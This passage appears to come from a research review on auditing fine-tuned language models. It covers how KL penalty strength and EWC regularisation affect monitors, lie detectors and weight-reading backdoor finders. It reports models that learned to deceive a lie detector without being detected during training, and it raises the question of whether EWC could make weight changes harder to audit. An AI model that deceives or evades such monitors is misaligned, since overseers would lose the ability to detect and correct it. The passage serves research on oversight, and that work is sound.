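The story-length experiment by Harris and colleagues comes closest to an audit at several KL strengths. The margin they subtracted from the reward doesn't change which model is best at a given $\beta$, so their three Llama models differed in effect only in the strength of the penalty. The monitor detected the models with weaker penalties sooner. But a weaker penalty also allows longer stories, so the models didn't all show the behavior equally strongly. The monitor was also given only the models' outputs.

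*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares a fixed KL coefficient with one that adjusts to keep the divergence at 0.15. The models learned to deceive without detection at almost the same rate either way, though their divergences were very different. However, the experiment used the lie detector during training rather than to audit finished models.

Searches found no audit that compared several KL penalty strengths at equal behavior strength, and no audit of a model trained with EWC.

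EWC would probably most affect tools that read the weight difference directly, such as the monitor built by Zhong and Raghunathan. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests another such tool, a language model that judges a fine-tuned model from a one-page summary of its weight change. Training the same behavior with EWC could produce a different pattern of weight changes, but no one has tested whether that pattern would be harder to read.
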